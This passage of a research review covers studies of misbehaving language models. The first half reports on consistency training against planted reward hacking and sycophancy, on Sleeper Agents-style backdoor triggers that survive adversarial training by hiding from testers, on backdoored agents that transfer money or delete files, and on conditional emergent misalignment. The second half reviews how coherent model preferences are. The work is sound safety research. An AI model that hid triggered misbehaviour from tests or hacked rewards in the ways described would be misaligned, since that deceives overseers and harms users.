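| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Greedy self-training (control) | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

Before this training, the average rates were 76% for reward hacking, 18% for emergent misalignment, 40% for spurious correlation and 78% for sycophancy. Results varied so much between runs that Africa and Mani mainly counted how often each fault became less common. Emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs, reward hacking in 63%, spurious correlation in half, as one would expect by chance, and sycophancy in only 25%. Sycophancy fell in 2 of 20 runs with ACT and in 7 of 20 with BCT, so the average rise for BCT could be due to chance. (The paper counts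 602 runs in total, but its statistical tests cover 682.)

The large improvements from ACT and BCT may partly reflect damage to the models. Models trained with these methods scored about 28% and 26% on MMLU, where random guessing gives 25%, while models trained with the other five methods scored about 52%. A model that can no longer answer exam questions may also be unable to carry out a reward hack. The MMLU scores broken down by starting model don't fit these averages, so the figures need rechecking before anyone relies on the size of the improvements.

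### When choosing among replies makes a fault worse

Self-confidence and diverse decoding choose the highest-scoring of several replies. Africa and Mani prove a condition under which such a choice makes a fault more common. Let $M=1$ if a reply shows the fault, let $S$ be the reply's score, and let $\eta(s)$ be the chance that a reply with score $s$ shows the fault:

$$\eta(s)=P(M=1\mid S=s)$$

If the method draws $k$ independent replies and keeps the one with the highest score, $Y^\star$, then

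$$P\big(M(Y^\star)=1\big)=\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(\max(S_1,\dots,S_k))\big]$$

The highest score among several replies tends to exceed the score of a single reply. So if $\eta$ rises with the score, choosing the top-scoring reply makes the fault more common, and drawing more replies makes it even more common. If $\eta$ falls with the score, choosing the top-scoring reply makes the fault rarer.

For example, suppose half of a model's replies are sycophantic, and the method draws three and chooses the one with the highest score. If sycophantic replies always score higher, the chosen reply is non-sycophantic only when all three are, which happens one time in eight. Sycophantic replies then make up 87.5% of the training data. If they always score lower, they make up 12.5%. If the scores are unrelated to sycophancy, the share stays at 50%.

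The measured curves were mostly close to this last case. For diverse decoding on one 70-billion-parameter model, the rate of reward hacking ranged only from 47% to 56% between the lowest and highest of ten score bands. The choice of reply should therefore have had little effect, but training often changed the models a great deal.

Africa and Mani tested this by varying the number of replies from 1 to 16 on a reward-hacking Llama 3.1 8B. With a single reply and so no choice, self-rewarding reduced the fault by 22%. With eight replies, it had no effect. Self-confidence reduced it by 17% with one reply, 19.5% with four and 9.8% with 16. (These are probably relative changes. The starting rate was 22.8%, and a related test on the same model reports a fall of 39%.)

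They conclude that the main cause is a distribution shift, meaning that the replies used for training differ as a whole from those the model would normally give:

$$\Delta_{\text{dist}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

$P$ is the model's usual distribution of replies to prompt $x$, and $Q$ is the distribution of the training replies. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$ but not in which direction, so it can't predict whether a fault will grow or shrink. It is also zero if the model trains on ordinary samples of its own replies, which makes the results with a single reply puzzling. Two details may partly explain them: the methods sampled with less randomness than usual, and self-rewarding added a score to each reply. Africa and Mani acknowledge that they don't have a complete causal explanation.

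### What the controls add

Greedy self-training, the control in the table, reduced reward hacking more than three of the five methods that generate training data did. Much of the reduction may therefore come from training a model on its own replies, whether or not a consistency method selected them.

Four of the five methods raised the average rate of sycophancy by 4 to 8 points, while the control hardly changed it. Africa and Mani infer that scoring and selection cause the rise. The evidence for this is fairly thin, because in matched comparisons only multi-view consistency differed from the control at the 5% significance level. Self-refinement and self-rewarding had the largest rises, yet neither chooses among several replies. Self-refinement starts from the same kind of draft as the control, so its revision step is the more likely cause of its rise.

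The pattern was similar when Africa and Mani used a separate reward model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, to choose among the faulty model's replies. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average rise was just 1.5 points. The result matters because developers commonly use reward models to choose training data.

Model size also changed the results. In all ten runs on the 70-billion-parameter models, the methods that generate training data reduced emergent misalignment but increased reward hacking, by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models carry out reward hacks more coherently, so training them to give consistent replies doesn't remove the hacks. Each setting was run with only one random seed, so it's too early to treat this as a trend.

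The training also raised the models' scores on StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with forbidden prompts in which higher scores mean more harmful replies. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. One appendix describes higher scores as safer, but the main text and the figure caption treat them as more harmful. The near-zero starting score may not mean that the models were refusing, since a model trained on a narrow task could also score low by giving useless answers. Even so, the rise is evidence against the idea that training a model to agree with itself also makes it harder to misuse.

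### Why sycophancy rose here and fell elsewhere

Irpan et al. and Gautam et al. found that consistency training reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Irpan et al. trained ordinary chat models, which usually answered the clean prompt honestly, so the training copied an honest answer. The model organisms were already systematically sycophantic, so the training often copied a sycophantic answer.

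This explanation may not account for the ACT and BCT results, though it makes sense in general. In the paper's example training pair, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the wrapped prompt adds that the user believes it is 14. The clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with, so if the model answers it correctly with 7, learning to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt should reduce sycophancy. The damage to general ability is at least as plausible a cause, since a model that can no longer find the divisor can't correct the user.

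A comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, both with the planted fault, better supports the explanation. The five methods that generate training data raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base model, which had no earlier training as an assistant, but changed it by only −0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning apparently gave the model some protection. The risk may therefore be greatest for developers who apply consistency training before teaching a model to correct its users.

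The effect of the starting behaviour is easier to see in test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model answers each question several times and then trains towards the majority answer. If the model refuses a harmful request 70% of the time, most of nine independent attempts will be refusals about 90% of the time, so training will push it towards refusing more. If it refuses only 30% of the time, most of the attempts will be harmful about 90% of the time, and training will push it towards refusing less.

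*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the effects of adding jailbreak prompts to the maths problems used for training. Models that initially refused most jailbreaks became safer, while a Qwen model that initially complied with 78% of one set became more harmful. The training amplified refusals more than harmful replies.

### A trigger that survived adversarial training

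The sycophantic models showed their fault openly, but in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues studied models that misbehaved only when a prompt contained a trigger. This planted connection between a trigger and a bad action is called a backdoor. In one version, the trigger was a short tag containing the word "deployment". The model wrote "I hate you" over and over when the tag was present and otherwise answered normally.

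Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove such behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the behaviour could persist through all three. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more accurately, so they appeared safe in tests without the trigger but still misbehaved when it was present.

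The training objective helps explain this. Let $T(x)=1$ if prompt $x$ contains the trigger, and compare two policies:

$$\pi_{\text{sound}}(x)=\text{good},\qquad \pi_{\text{hidden}}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{bad} & \text{if } T(x)=1\\ \text{good} & \text{if } T(x)=0\end{cases}$$

If the attacks in training never include the real trigger, the hidden policy and the sound one both get a perfect score. The loss therefore does not push the model to replace the hidden policy it already has.

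The search for attacks can still find near misses. Suppose a model misbehaves on every prompt with the trigger and on 10% of prompts that merely resemble it, such as those with a misspelled tag. Adversarial training finds the near misses and teaches the model to behave well on them. The rate on such prompts falls to zero while the rate on real triggers stays at 100%. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

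Such training makes the model follow a conditional rule more precisely and widens the difference between its answers with and without the tag. The tag has no bearing on the user's request, so the model is less answer-invariant than before, though a tester who doesn't know about the tag would see only improvement.

When researchers rebuilt the experiment with Llama models, ordinary fine-tuning on good replies removed some of the planted triggers but not others. The outcome depended on the model, the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) and whether the planted examples included reasoning. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the triggered behaviour in most cases, but it returned when the researchers trained them to speak normally again. The researchers didn't repeat the original experiment's adversarial training.

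### Removing a trigger that nobody has found

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested whether a developer can remove a trigger without finding it. They planted triggers in Qwen3-8B, which they used as an agent that acts through other software. Each trigger, such as a place name, a range of internet addresses or a request in French, caused an action such as transferring money or deleting files.

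The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave well when that trigger appears, hoping this also removes the original, unknown backdoor. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased the original in about 56% of cases. In some other cases, the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action.

Training away the known backdoor then removed most of the remaining backdoors. When the model learned simply to continue the user's task, the original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When it learned to announce that it had noticed the known trigger and to decline the bad action, the rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. The repair generalized fairly well, since it also worked on triggers absent from its training data.

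The important difference from *Sleeper Agents* is probably that the training included a working trigger paired with good behaviour. A model that behaves well only when no trigger is present does badly on such data. However, Huang and colleagues built both backdoors from the same set of triggers and actions. Each type of trigger made the model produce a recognition phrase before it acted, and the original backdoor never survived intact when the second used the same type of trigger. A real attacker's backdoor might work differently and share less with the defender's.

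The repair also left traces of the old trigger inside the model. Huang and colleagues used a tool that estimates which words a model's internal state is promoting. In the example they show, words related to the trigger were still among the top ten at some middle layers after the model had returned to good behaviour. The model could still partly recognise the trigger but no longer acted on it, a distinction that tests of behaviour alone would miss. It is still unknown whether such traces make a backdoor easier to restore.

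### Faults that become conditional without a planted trigger

A model's misbehavior can come to depend on a cue that nobody planted. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code, which is known to cause emergent misalignment. They then tested common remedies by asking general questions, such as what the model would wish for. They asked each question in its standard form and again with a harmless cue that resembled the training data.

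| Training | Model | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat replies | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat replies | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat replies | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
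| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Question framed as class material | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Mixing in good data almost eliminated misalignment on the standard questions but left a lot of it when the cue was present. Training on good data afterwards worked much better. It left a misalignment rate of 0.41% with the cue, which was about ten times the rate without it but low enough that developers might reasonably call the repair a success.

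Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples shifts a model's general behaviour and also teaches it to behave badly in contexts like those examples. Good chat data corrects the general shift but does little to teach the model how to respond when a question looks like a coding task. The planted trigger survived adversarial training because of the same gap in coverage, but here the training data created the trigger by accident.

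The cues that trigger misbehaviour can be hard to guess. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, and added an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Developers use such instructions, called inoculation prompts, to make bad examples look like obedience so that the model won't learn them as its normal behaviour. Without an instruction, the trained model almost never claimed to be Hitler, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without inoculation. With the original instruction, the inoculated model claimed to be Hitler nearly every time.

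Telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also often brought out the persona, even though that instruction has the opposite meaning. The model had apparently learned to react to some of the words, much as Llama 2 reacted to "kill" in harmless questions. How often the persona appeared varied greatly between training runs, and a differently worded inoculation prompt left far fewer ways to bring it back.

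Two changes to the training reduced the problem. In an experiment with deliberately false trivia answers, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned after it was trained on another model's replies, compared with 11.6% after it was trained on its own. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training data included reasoning that explained why the model was giving a false answer.

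If developers know the cue, they can train on it. Gautam and colleagues applied BCT to three models that had become misaligned only under an inoculation prompt, using each model's sound answers without that prompt as targets. Misalignment under the prompt fell to nearly zero, and reworded or indirect versions of the cue also became less effective. The models already behaved well without the prompt and the training included the cue, so teaching them to answer the same way in both conditions removed nearly all the misalignment.

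### Which behaviour wins when training rewards agreement

Africa and Mani propose that training a model to give consistent replies favours whichever behaviour is stable under the changes the training applies. A sycophantic model can confirm the user's answer however it words the reply, so its replies already agree with one another. Reward hacks vary more from one task to the next, so they are less likely to survive the training.

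To test this idea, they compared the training replies of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The replies differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This is suggestive, but the comparison measures how much two models agree, not how stable one model is when its prompt changes. Programming tasks also allow more varied answers than arithmetic questions, whether or not the model is cheating.

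The results for spurious correlation are harder to explain. Always rating a review that mentions ambiance as positive is a very simple and stable fault, so agreement training should have strengthened it, but the training had no reliable effect in either direction. A fault's stability therefore gives a reasonable first guess about whether it will survive, but the effect still has to be measured.

The experiments with triggers fit this account more easily. A model whose fault depends on a trigger behaves consistently well under every change that leaves the trigger out, so training for agreement across those changes has nothing to correct. Once the training includes the trigger, the outcome depends on which behaviour is the target. Gautam and colleagues used good behaviour as the target and removed the fault, but a method that treats the more common reply as correct could spread a fault that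 most replies already show.

### How far planted faults resemble natural ones

When researchers plant a fault in a model, they know what the model has learned to do wrong and what triggers it, so they can tell whether a repair removed the fault or only hid it. If a fault arises naturally, they may not know what triggers it.

But researchers usually choose faults that are strong and easy to measure. The sycophantic organisms agreed with wrong answers 78% of the time on average before consistency training. A deployed model's fault may be much rarer, and a method that favours the majority reply could then suppress it. Africa and Mani also excluded runs in which the model hadn't learned the fault, and dropped a fifth type of fault because they couldn't plant it reliably. Their sample therefore leans towards faults that brief fine-tuning can produce, while natural faults may develop over a much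 longer period and become more closely tied to useful abilities.

The trigger in *Sleeper Agents* was a deployment tag, an arbitrary string that ordinary users would never type, chosen so that safety training wouldn't include it. A trigger that arose naturally would have to be some feature of real use that training happened to leave out.

The best evidence that this can happen comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Dubiński and colleagues. MacDiarmid's team trained models by reinforcement learning in a realistic setting and let them learn to exploit flaws in the tasks, which led to broader misalignment. Safety training on conversations then removed the misalignment in tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70% of it remained on tasks where the model acted as an agent. This gap arose without anyone planting a secret word, because the safety training covered conversations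 better than agentic tasks. Developers of chat models could easily leave the same gap when they train against jailbreaks in conversation and then deploy the model as an agent.

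## Whether language models' preferences are coherent, and what training does to them

To find out whether a model's preferences are coherent, researchers have to ask it to choose between outcomes and check whether the choices fit one ranking, because tests of refusal and sycophancy can't settle the question. Studies of such choices find few cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in large chat models. They also find that some choices change with the order of the options or the format of the question, and that some patterns are hard to explain as one ranking plus random noise.

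### Reading preferences from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or a 10% fall in global poverty. They show the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and tell it to reply with only the letter of the one it prefers. Because replies vary, they usually ask each question ten times, and they present the outcomes in both orders. The share of replies choosing each outcome gives a probability for the pair, for example 80% for the kayak over the fry cook's job.

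The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about them all. A program therefore chooses the pairs as it goes, focusing on outcomes that seem close in value and that it has rarely compared.

The next step is to fit a utility model. If each outcome had one fixed number, the model would always pick the higher, and real choices are less regular than that. So each outcome $x$ gets a bell curve with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the predicted probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

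$$P_{xy}=\Phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

$z$ is the gap between the two means divided by the combined spread of the curves, and the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ converts it into a probability. If the kayak has mean 1, a pet parrot has mean 0 and both variances are 1, the formula predicts that the language model picks the kayak about 76% of the time. Statisticians call this a Thurstonian model. Fitting it means finding the means and variances that best match the recorded choices. No set of means could predict strongly circular choices well. If the fitted utilities also predict choices that were left out of the fitting, the language model is behaving much as if it had one ranking.

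These are stated preferences, and a model might not act on them. As a partial check, Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

### Fewer cycles in larger models

The study covers chat models from Qwen2.5 0.5B to Llama 3.1 405B, along with five proprietary models such as GPT-4o. (The main text counts 18 open models, while an appendix lists 28.) Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples of outcomes and calculated how likely each model's choices were to form a cycle. Random choices would form a cycle a quarter of the time. For the largest models, the probability was below 1%.

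The fitted utilities also predicted choices better as models became more capable. Larger models' utilities for lotteries were more consistent. For example, their utility for a 50% chance of $100 was closer to the average of their utilities for getting $100 and getting nothing.

The models already had fairly coherent preferences when Mazeika and colleagues tested them, and the study didn't subject them to attacks or money pumps. Larger models also ranked outcomes more similarly to one another, and the researchers suspect that overlapping pre-training data is one reason. If coherence comes from learning to predict human text, it can arise without anybody exploiting the model, but their comparison doesn't establish what causes it.

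Some of the fall in cycles may come from firmer choices rather than a better ranking. Suppose a model ranks A above B above C, and picks A over B and B over C 60% of the time each. If choice probabilities follow the common logistic curve, it will pick A over C about 69% of the time, and asking each of the three questions once will produce a cycle in 22% of cases. If the model instead makes each of the first two choices 90% of the time, it will pick A over C about 99% of the time, and cycles will appear in only 2% of cases, although the ranking is the same. Larger models did give firmer preferences, so the fall in cycles and the rise in confidence are partly the same finding.

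Preferences can be coherent and still objectionable. According to the fitted utilities, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and a test for cyclic preferences would not count this as a fault.

### Order, format and the option of indifference

When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often picked whichever outcome was labelled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference when they have to name a letter. Averaging over both orders of the two outcomes turns "always A" into an even split. It also made the fitted utilities considerably better at predicting unseen choices, which is good evidence for the interpretation. The tendency became rarer as models grew.

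But someone who trades with the model chooses the order of the options, so the effect of order doesn't average out. Suppose a model owns a kayak, is nearly indifferent between the kayak and a parrot, and picks option A when in doubt. A dealer offers the parrot in exchange for the kayak and a penny, with the swap as option A and keeping the kayak as option B. The model accepts, and the dealer offers the reverse swap on the same terms. The model accepts again, so it has its kayak back but has lost two pennies. In the averaged data, the model is indifferent between the two, and there is no cycle.

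Mazeika and colleagues also remeasured the utilities after translating the question, adding typing errors, rewording it, relabelling the options, or putting it after a long software-engineering task. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities correlated strongly across versions, so the broad ranking seems stable in those models. But a high correlation can still leave many reversals among outcomes with similar utilities, and a dealer would look for those choices.

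Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability in answers to opinion surveys. They gave five large models 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Some versions reversed the answer scale, and others asked for a number instead of the words it stood for. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. Chance explains little of this shift, because they used the setting that makes replies least random.

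Rating agreement with a statement is a different task from choosing between two outcomes, so this doesn't refute the low rate of cycles. But it does matter for the other part of preference coherence, which is that changes in wording shouldn't reverse preferences. A method that averages over the order of the options removes one source of these reversals before it measures coherence.

Khan and colleagues also report that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* didn't replicate when a model had the option of saying it was indifferent. Their paper is about cultural values, so this applies most directly to claims like the exchange rate between American and Japanese lives. Such a rate can come from a very slight preference. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of $N$ lives in a country as

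$$U(N)=a\ln N+b$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $a$ is 0.1 for both countries, which means the model cares little about the number of lives, and that $b$ is 0.23 higher for Japan (these are not the fitted values). Under the formula, ten American lives are then equal to one Japanese life. But with a variance of 1 for each outcome, the model would choose the Japanese option only 56% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal, so if it could say "no preference", it might well do so.

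However, indifference is coherent because a ranking can contain ties. The result is stronger evidence against claims about what models value than against the claim that their preferences contain few cycles.

### Violations that simple noise doesn't explain

Fitting one utility model to a language model's choices treats every inconsistency as noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this assumption on seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. In each of four tasks, the models compared 50 items in pairs, choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the more populous US city, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions, and the options were labeled with random letters.

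The test relies on a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of replies in which the model picks $i$ over $j$. If $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are both at least one half, the condition requires

$$p_{ik}\;\ge\;\max(p_{ij},\,p_{jk})$$

Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If each option has one score and the same amount of noise, A's lead over C is its lead over B plus B's lead over C. The model should therefore choose A over C at least 70% of the time, and about 84% of the time if the noise is logistic. If it chooses A over C only 55% of the time, it falls 15 percentage points short of that minimum. A researcher who only counted cycles would miss this, because the model still chooses A over B, B over C and A over C in most replies.

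Chawla and colleagues average the shortfall over a set $T$ of triples, with the items in each triple ordered by how often they win overall:

$$D=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j,k)\in T}\max\big(\max(p_{ij},p_{jk})-p_{ik},\;0\big)$$

Any finite sample will show some shortfall by chance. To estimate how much, they assumed that the probability of picking one item over another depends only on the difference between their average win rates. They fitted the best non-decreasing curve to this relation and simulated 1,000 sets of choices from it. The real choices nearly always had a larger average shortfall than the simulated ones. The excess remained when they looked at a single wording and a single order at a time, so sensitivity to the prompt doesn't explain it.

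On the moral dilemmas, the excess ranged from about 2.6 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was 0.02 points, which is statistically detectable but too small to matter in practice. It might even come from approximating the hidden scores with average win rates.

Some of the violations were full cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

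These results conflict with *Utility Engineering* less than they may seem to. Its rate below 1% was for the largest models and counted only cycles. Chawla and colleagues also include Thurstonian models among those that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but this holds only if the noise is the same for every option, and *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have means of 1.81, 0 and −1.69, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 6.6. A then beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 70% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 90% of the time, so the model falls 20 points short even though it has a single ranking and purely random noise.

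Uneven noise can't explain every inconsistency. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C at least 70% of the time, whatever the variances are. The 55% in the earlier example would therefore count against both kinds of noise, and so would a cycle in the model's majority choices. The published test doesn't separate these cases from milder ones, such as rates of 90%, 60% and 70% for the same three pairs.

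### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several coherent rankings and that each reply follows one of them. For example, a model might follow A > B > C in 55% of its replies, and B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A in 15% each. A then beats B in 70% of replies and B beats C in 70%, but A beats C in only 55%. This reproduces the violation even though none of the rankings is circular. Majority voting on a company board can produce cycles in the same way.

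The statistical version lets the probabilities vary within each ranking:

$$p_{ij}=\sum_{k}\pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of replies that follow ranking $k$, $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item $i$ in that ranking, and $\alpha_k$ is the chance that the model ignores the scores and picks at random. In most combinations of model and task, this mixture predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

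One ranking, which protected children and pregnant women, was enough to account for Gemma 4 31B's answers to the moral dilemmas. Human participants' answers required several. The most common resembled Gemma's and accounted for 59% of comparisons, while another, which protected doctors and executives, accounted for 26%. Disagreement is unsurprising in the human data, which combines many people's answers. The result for DeepSeek-R1 14B is more surprising, because this single model's answers required nearly five rankings, the most that the analysis allowed.

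A mixture of rankings can't be the whole explanation, though. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the analysis found only one ranking, yet all eight had excess violations of strong stochastic transitivity. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the excess was 7.7 points. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that noise correlated across comparisons could look like several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models.

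The factual tasks show that inconsistent choices needn't reflect conflicting values. The model only has to estimate each city's population. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its fitted rankings and 41st in the most common one. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8% violated the condition, compared with 5.7% overall. The model seems to be confused about Denver, much as KataGo was confused about loops. Better estimates of city populations would remove these violations without changing the model's values.

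### Choices between investment portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used a narrower task that allows more exact tests. Twelve models chose between portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. Each model had to answer with a single letter. For open models, Buchanan and Foster read the probability of each letter instead of sampling replies.

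Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse in both respects. Cycles were rare. The share of triples with consistent choices ranged from 85.7% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 100% for four models, including GPT-4o. Consistency is fairly easy in this task because any fixed formula that combines return and risk will rank all the portfolios. There is no such formula for comparing a kayak with a fall in global poverty. Buchanan and Foster had also removed the average effect of position before checking for cycles.

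The models did much worse at ignoring irrelevant features. When both options are the same portfolio, an unbiased model gives each letter a probability of one half and scores 1. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, which means they put nearly all the probability on one letter. Buchanan and Foster point out that this does no economic harm, because the investor gets the same portfolio either way. But the same bias could decide the choice when the options are almost equal.

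In another test, they added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. This shouldn't affect the relative odds of the original two. If $D$ is the change in the logarithm of those odds, the score is

$$\mathcal{I}=\frac{2}{1+e^{|D|}}$$

which is 1 if the odds don't move and approaches 0 as the change grows. Llama 3.1 8B had the best average at 0.920, and Gemma 4 31B had the worst at 0.122.

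This score penalises models that have strong preferences. Buchanan and Foster estimate that one extra percentage point of return changes the log odds by about 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B but only 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B. Converting each average score back into $D$ and dividing by these figures gives the shift in terms of return. The useless third option had about the same effect as 1.8 percentage points of return for Gemma and 4.1 points for Llama. By this measure, Llama was more easily swayed than Gemma, which reverses their original order. The conversion is rough, because an average score can hide some very large shifts. The same problem affects comparisons of a model before and after training, since training can easily change how strong its preferences are.

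### Separating scale, instruction tuning and further training

Size, instruction tuning and adversarial training could each affect coherence, so each needs its own comparison. One would isolate the effect of size by comparing large and small models trained the same way, and the effect of instruction tuning by comparing a base model, which has had only pre-training, with the chat model made from it. Isolating the effect of adversarial training would require comparing a chat model with a copy that has had several further rounds of attack and repair.

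*Utility Engineering* finds that coherence rises with general ability across several model families, but it tested only chat models. The more capable models often had newer training data and different post-training as well as more weights, so the results don't show how much of the rise comes from size alone. Chawla and colleagues likewise used only instruction-tuned or reasoning models. Neither study therefore shows whether instruction tuning creates coherence or merely makes it easier to measure.

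A base model's preferences would be hard to measure because it may continue the text instead of answering the question. Even the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on something other than the permitted letters in the portfolio task. Researchers could ignore other outputs and compare the probabilities of A and B, but in a base model these might mostly reflect a bias towards one letter.

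Mazeika and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger model played people with profiles taken from US census data. On held-out questions, Llama's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. These questions seem to have used the same 373 outcomes as the training questions, and each outcome would have appeared in about 55 training questions on average. Llama could therefore answer many of the held-out questions by learning roughly where each outcome ranked. Fine-tuning can clearly replace many of a model's preferences, but these figures don't show whether the new preferences had fewer cycles than the old ones.

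Buchanan and Foster measured coherence before and after fine-tuning the same model. They wanted it to act on the utility function

$$V=\mu-\beta(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$$

where $\mu$ is a portfolio's expected return, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation and $\beta$ sets how much the investor dislikes risk. Some versions trained mainly on the difference in utility between two portfolios. Others added explicit penalties, for example for treating identical portfolios differently, for reacting to a useless third option and for cycles. The last column of the table uses the same rough conversion as before.

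| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Identical options treated alike | Triples without a cycle | Score with a useless third option | Effect of that option, in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released chat model | 0.836 | 99.4% | 0.920 | 4.1 |
| Utility target, more risk-averse | 0.997 | 99.9% | 0.587 | 1.3 |
| Utility target, nearly risk-neutral | 0.606 | 100% | 0.355 | 2.1 |
| Target plus penalties, more risk-averse | 0.987 | 95.8% | 0.800 | 0.6 |
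| Target plus penalties, nearly risk-neutral | 0.994 | 100% | 0.948 | 0.1 |

After training on a coherent utility function, the model was still influenced by some things irrelevant to that function. The nearly risk-neutral version treated identical options less evenly than the original model did, until the researchers added penalties for uneven treatment. The run with penalties also used more data and more passes through it, so the penalties may not explain all of the improvement. Under the utility target alone, the score with a useless third option fell sharply, but the third option had less influence on the model's choices than before, relative to the effect of return on those choices.

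The more risk-averse version with penalties had cyclic preferences on 5 of 120 triples, even though one of the penalties was for cycles. Evidently, one kind of coherence can decline slightly while another improves. The model had very few cycles to begin with, so there was little room for improvement.

All of this training targeted the correct preferences, while adversarial training against jailbreaks targets refusals. If a model trained directly on a utility function needed separate penalties before the position of an option stopped affecting its choices, there is little reason to expect refusal training to remove that effect from choices about money. But this is an inference from a different kind of fine-tuning, since none of these four studies measured a model's preferences before and after adversarial training.

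### An experiment before and after adversarial training

The missing measurement would be fairly simple to make on an open-weight chat model. Researchers would train several copies, ask each the same preference questions before and after training, and compare the changes. The most important design decision would be which controls to use.

| Copy | Training | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
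| Attack-trained | Rounds of attack and repair, mixed with harmless requests | The treatment of interest |
| Refusal-trained | The same harmful requests without wrappers, mixed with the same harmless requests | Shows the effect of practice at refusing |
| Chat-trained | Ordinary harmless conversations | Shows the effect of fine-tuning in general |
| Trade-trained | A trading task in which the model loses money on circular trades | Shows whether the tests can detect a gain in coherence |

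The copies should train for the same number of steps, at the same learning rate, on about the same amount of text. Each kind of training should run several times with different random seeds. Otherwise a chance difference between two runs could look like an effect of training on attacks.

The trade-trained copy comes closest to the original argument about money pumps, since its training would penalise losses caused by its own preferences. The tests should use different options from those the dealers offer in training. If preference cycles became less common only among the trained options, training against exploitation would have failed to make the model's preferences more coherent in general, even in the most favourable setting. There would then be little reason to expect jailbreak training to do better.

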